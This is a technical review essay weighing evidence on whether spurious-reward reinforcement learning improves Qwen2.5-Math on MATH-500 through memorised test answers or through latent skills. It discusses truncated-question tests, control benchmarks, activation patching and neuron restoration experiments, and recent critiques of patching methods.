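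These results are very hard to explain without exposure to the test problems. Llama's 3.8% suggests that only a few of the endings are easy to guess. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's technical report also acknowledges that contamination is possible, because the training and test portions of MATH are so similar.

The truncated questions are weaker evidence that the model had stored the answers. In one problem, the task is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, completed the question, wrote out a solution and got the correct answer, 7. It had clearly recalled the question, but it could then have worked out the answer by counting the divisors of 24 that are greater than 1.

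Lan and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math answer without written reasoning. It did better with the original numbers than with new ones, which suggests that it had also stored some answers.

### Is generated arithmetic a fair control?

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether random rewards would also help on problems that the model could not have seen. They wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. In separate experiments with five-step and ten-step expressions, they trained the model on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others.

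The answers are often long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. For correct training they instead used

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the right one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.001, or about 0.80.

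With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than the model's mathematical strength, caused the gains on MATH-500.

The experiment cannot support the second conclusion, because the two tests differ in much more than exposure. MATH-500 requires a model to read a problem and choose a method, and its answers are usually short. In the generated expressions, every operation is given, but the calculations are long. A model that sets problems up well in Python but has to guess what the code would print could improve on MATH-500 without improving on the generated expressions.

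The clipping argument also makes the comparison less informative. Wu and colleagues say that random rewards strengthen tokens that already have a high probability, and they measured typical probabilities of about 0.5 on the ten-step problems. A model can be confident because it has seen the problems before or because it is good at easy problems. Wu and colleagues also found that the model's solutions changed less during training on MATH-500 than on arithmetic. They read this as a sign of recall, but a confident model would repeat itself whether its confidence came from exposure or from skill.

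The AIME results are a better control, because AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are successive years of the same competition. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards and wrong-answer rewards each raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This supports the explanation that the models had already been exposed to the 2024 questions, and it matches the truncated-question results for the two years. However, each test has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions.

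### Whether the explanations exclude each other

The two explanations overlap. Both sides use clipping to explain how random rewards can strengthen likely outputs, but they disagree about which outputs matter, and those outputs may even be the same. When Qwen models answered truncated questions correctly, their solutions sometimes contained Python, which led Wu and colleagues to suspect that the models had trained on web pages containing the problems and worked solutions. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story. A model that had learned code solutions to these particular problems might behave this way, relying on memory for the method but not for the answer.

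In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues also conclude that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements", so there is little disagreement about how to interpret such a gain on MATH-500.

Exposure to test items cannot explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated school mathematics problems. One version came from the end of the main pretraining and another from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused text. They trained both on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of solutions.

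| Version of OLMo-2 | Score before | Average gain, two sets of solutions | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 and 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| 5 billion tokens later | 13.5% | 4.5 and 13.7 points | 80.0% |

The average gains are much smaller than the best results, so random rewards are an unreliable training method. But a rise from 13.5% to 80.0% on new problems is far too large to come from picking the luckiest run among models whose ability hadn't changed.

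Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A slightly later version started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, no run ever exceeded 23%. The model could improve without real problems to solve, as long as the prompt included the instruction to solve one.

These results suggest that the gains come from skills a model has practised but does not yet use reliably. They do not rule out that Qwen2.5-Math recalls answers on MATH-500, because OLMo's gains show only that recall is not necessary for improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a third explanation, that an accurate model writes fewer wrong solutions for a random reward to reinforce. But Mao and colleagues' two versions differed even when they trained on identical solutions, so accuracy cannot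 be the whole explanation either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, calls the question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Looking for recall in the layers

These experiments don't show what happens inside Qwen2.5-Math when it answers a complete MATH-500 question. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the original model with the version that Shao and colleagues trained on misleading rewards. They called a question "leaked" if the original model got it wrong and the trained one got it right, and "stable" if both got it right.

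They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | the question and earlier answer tokens)).

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. As training on wrong answers continued, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math, while the full text, including the questions, became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a sign that training had built a shortcut from questions to stored answers at the expense of the model's general language ability.

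Answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, the clean comparison. But LiveMathBench is much harder than MATH-500, and the trained model solves only 21% of it. A model would have high perplexity on the answers to such hard questions whether or not it had seen them.

To find where the recall happens, the researchers used activation patching between two models instead of two prompts. They inserted values from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy gain this reproduced. The neuron layers mattered more than attention. Accuracy was high when they patched any layer up to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They identified layers 18 to 20 as the trigger for recall, and layers 21 and 22 as an adapter that reshapes the signal.

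Earlier layers did about as well as layers 18 to 20 in the patching test, so the patching curve alone does not single out those three layers. Yan and colleagues also rely on two other measurements. The internal values for leaked and stable questions moved apart fastest in layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier could best tell the two groups apart at layer 20. But stable questions are ones the model always got right, so they are probably easier, and the classifier may have detected that difference in difficulty.

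They then restored the original weights in the neurons of selected layers. The table gives accuracy on leaked questions.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18 to 20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21 and 22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. This is good evidence that changes in these layers contributed to the gain. The evidence that they matter more than layers 21 and 22 is weak. Every percentage is a multiple of two, which suggests about 50 questions in each set, so the difference between restoring layers 18 to 20 and restoring layers 21 and 22 is about three questions on each benchmark.

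Restoring layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reducing correct answers from 15 of 38 to one. Qwen3-8B also completed truncated questions from memory, but its patching curve resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues infer that training activated its memory less, but the curve may simply be an unreliable sign of exposure.

### What the label "leaked" covers

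A model's answer to a question can change from wrong to right after training for many reasons. The trained model may have put its answer in the required format, written code that it would previously have left out, or recalled the answer. The change can also be due to chance. A model with a 78% chance of answering each question correctly will miss about 22% of them on one attempt and get most of those right on the next, with no training in between.

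In the paper's reset experiment, the original model scores 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, even though a question counts as leaked only if that model got it wrong. The two measurements may have used different prompts or settings, or the model may usually solve these questions and have missed them once. Either way, the original model was able to solve most of them.

Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math completed only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. When given 80%, it completed 2.9% of the questions, and Llama completed 2.2%. If Qwen2.5-Math had stored MinervaMath, the test did not detect it. The large changes on MinervaMath may therefore have little to do with exposure to its questions.

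One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell recall from calculation, even in a single answer. The task is to solve −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 in the form a < x < b and then find a + b. Yan and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the values in a middle layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. They found that layer 23 strongly favoured the correct answer, 4, and interpreted this as the release of a stored solution. But the model had already written that a is −1 and b is 5, so the layer may have been adding them.

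### Turning the score up and down

Yan and colleagues also changed the strength of ten neurons in a layer while the model answered. In layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8%, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4%. The same changes had no systematic effect on the clean benchmark.

They chose the neurons with the score

s = |k| · (1 + λ · share of the correct answer's tokens among the neuron's top ten),

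where k is the neuron's activity, λ is a weight, and the top ten are the tokens that the neuron most favours. The formula uses the correct answer. Strengthening neurons that favour "4" should make "4" more likely whether the model remembers it or has worked it out. The effects are also small. The detailed results move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions, so 4 points is fewer than two of them.

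One example is a problem about an infinite sum of Fibonacci fractions. The right answer is 2, but the model normally got it wrong. When the researchers strengthened the neurons, the model listed invented partial sums that rose past 2 to 2.519, then concluded that they converged to 2. The answer clearly did not come from the written calculation. It may have come from memory, or the researchers may have strengthened neurons that favour "2".

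The researchers' last experiment has better controls. They ran a classifier at layer 19 on each question and halved the activity of 50 neurons only if the classifier flagged the question.

| Questions | Flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong then right | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
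| OlymMATH (easy) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The classifier can evidently tell these MATH-500 questions from newer ones, and weakening the neurons removed 19 correct answers. But the classifier seldom flagged questions from the newer benchmarks, so the model ran normally on nearly all of them. Those results therefore do not show how weakening the neurons would affect an unfamiliar problem. The MATH-500 score also started at 100% and could only fall. Weakening 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same 79 questions would show how much of that drop would come from disturbing the model at all.

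Yan and colleagues cite *The reasoning-memorization interplay in language models is mediated by a single direction* (Hong and colleagues, 2025). A direction is a fixed pattern of change in the values that pass from layer to layer, and adding more or less of it steers the model between reasoning and recall. This account is simpler than a trigger with an adapter, but the two are compatible, since layers 18 to 20 could be where Qwen2.5-Math moves along such a direction. Measuring the values along this direction could also be a convenient way to test whether a single answer was recalled or reasoned out. The test would first have to distinguish recall from reasoning on the same question, because a difference between factual questions and mathematics problems might reflect only the subject.

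### The 2026 criticism of patching

Several papers in 2026 examined how much experiments like these can establish. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that the effect of changing one component may depend on the state of another, which patching components one at a time generally cannot detect. They consider an idealised case with linear connections and all polynomial explanations up to degree three. With two components, the space of these explanations has 10 dimensions, and single patches can determine only 7 of them. With five components, single patches can determine 16 of 56.

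They propose measuring all four combinations. If Y(A, B) is the result with both components changed, and 0 marks an unchanged component, the interaction is

T = Y(A, B) − Y(A, 0) − Y(0, B) + Y(0, 0).

If T is zero, the two effects add up. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, T was typically only 2.6% of the size of the effect, so single patches can be a good guide.

Yan and colleagues' results for MinervaMath allow the same calculation, with weights in place of activations. The original model scored 50%. It scored 42% with the trained weights in layers 18 to 20 alone, 32% with those in layers 21 and 22 alone, and 46% with both. So T = 46 − 42 − 32 + 50 = 22 points. The exact value is very uncertain with so few questions, but it fits their claim that the two groups of layers work together. The effect of layers 18 to 20 also depends on the weights in the other layers. Their trained weights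 raised the score by 16 points inside the trained model but lowered it by 8 points inside the original one.

Even with both groups of trained layers, the model scored below the original's 50%, so these five layers are not enough to produce the gain. The low score may, however, be a fault of the test. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied what happens when researchers keep a suspected circuit and replace the signals around it. The circuit then gets inputs it would not normally receive, and may score badly or well for that reason alone.

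To find out how often this misleads, they compared pairs of equally large circuits. They checked whether the standard faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's outputs match the full model's, was higher for the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In one of the small models with known mechanisms that they also used, an altered circuit scored higher than the true mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons when they replaced the outside signals with zeros. When they restored selected normal signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

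Nobody knows how Qwen2.5-Math actually produces its MATH-500 answers, so Yan and colleagues' circuit has not passed a comparable check. Researchers could run one by training a model on a known set of test items and seeing whether the same analysis picks out those items and no others.

A third criticism concerns speed. Patching every component of a large model takes too long, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If M is the output measure and δ is the change in a component's value, then

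true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

and the fast method keeps only the first term. H describes how the gradient itself changes. For M = a², with a going from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3 and the estimate is 2. The second term supplies the missing 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 15% on a task about names and 42% on factual recall. Adding the second term helped much more with names than with facts. This was true even when they applied it in five small steps, which reduced the error to 3% for names and 32% for facts. Yan and colleagues replaced values directly, so this criticism does not affect their results, but it would affect anyone who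 used the fast method to search a larger model for signs of recall.

### From stored questions to recalled answers

The truncated questions remain stronger evidence of exposure than the work on the layers. They need no access to the model's internals, they cover all of MATH-500, and the contrast with Llama and with newer tests is very large. The work on the layers adds little because it begins with questions chosen for their change in score rather than for any sign that the model had seen them.

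It helps answer the next question, whether stored material affects the answers to complete questions. The selective experiment is the most direct evidence on this. Even if all 19 lost answers came from memory, they amount to 3.8% of MATH-500. The model still correctly answered the other 109 questions that had changed from wrong to right, including 60 of the 79 on which the researchers weakened the neurons. It may have worked those answers out, or recalled them through parts of the network that the experiment did not alter.
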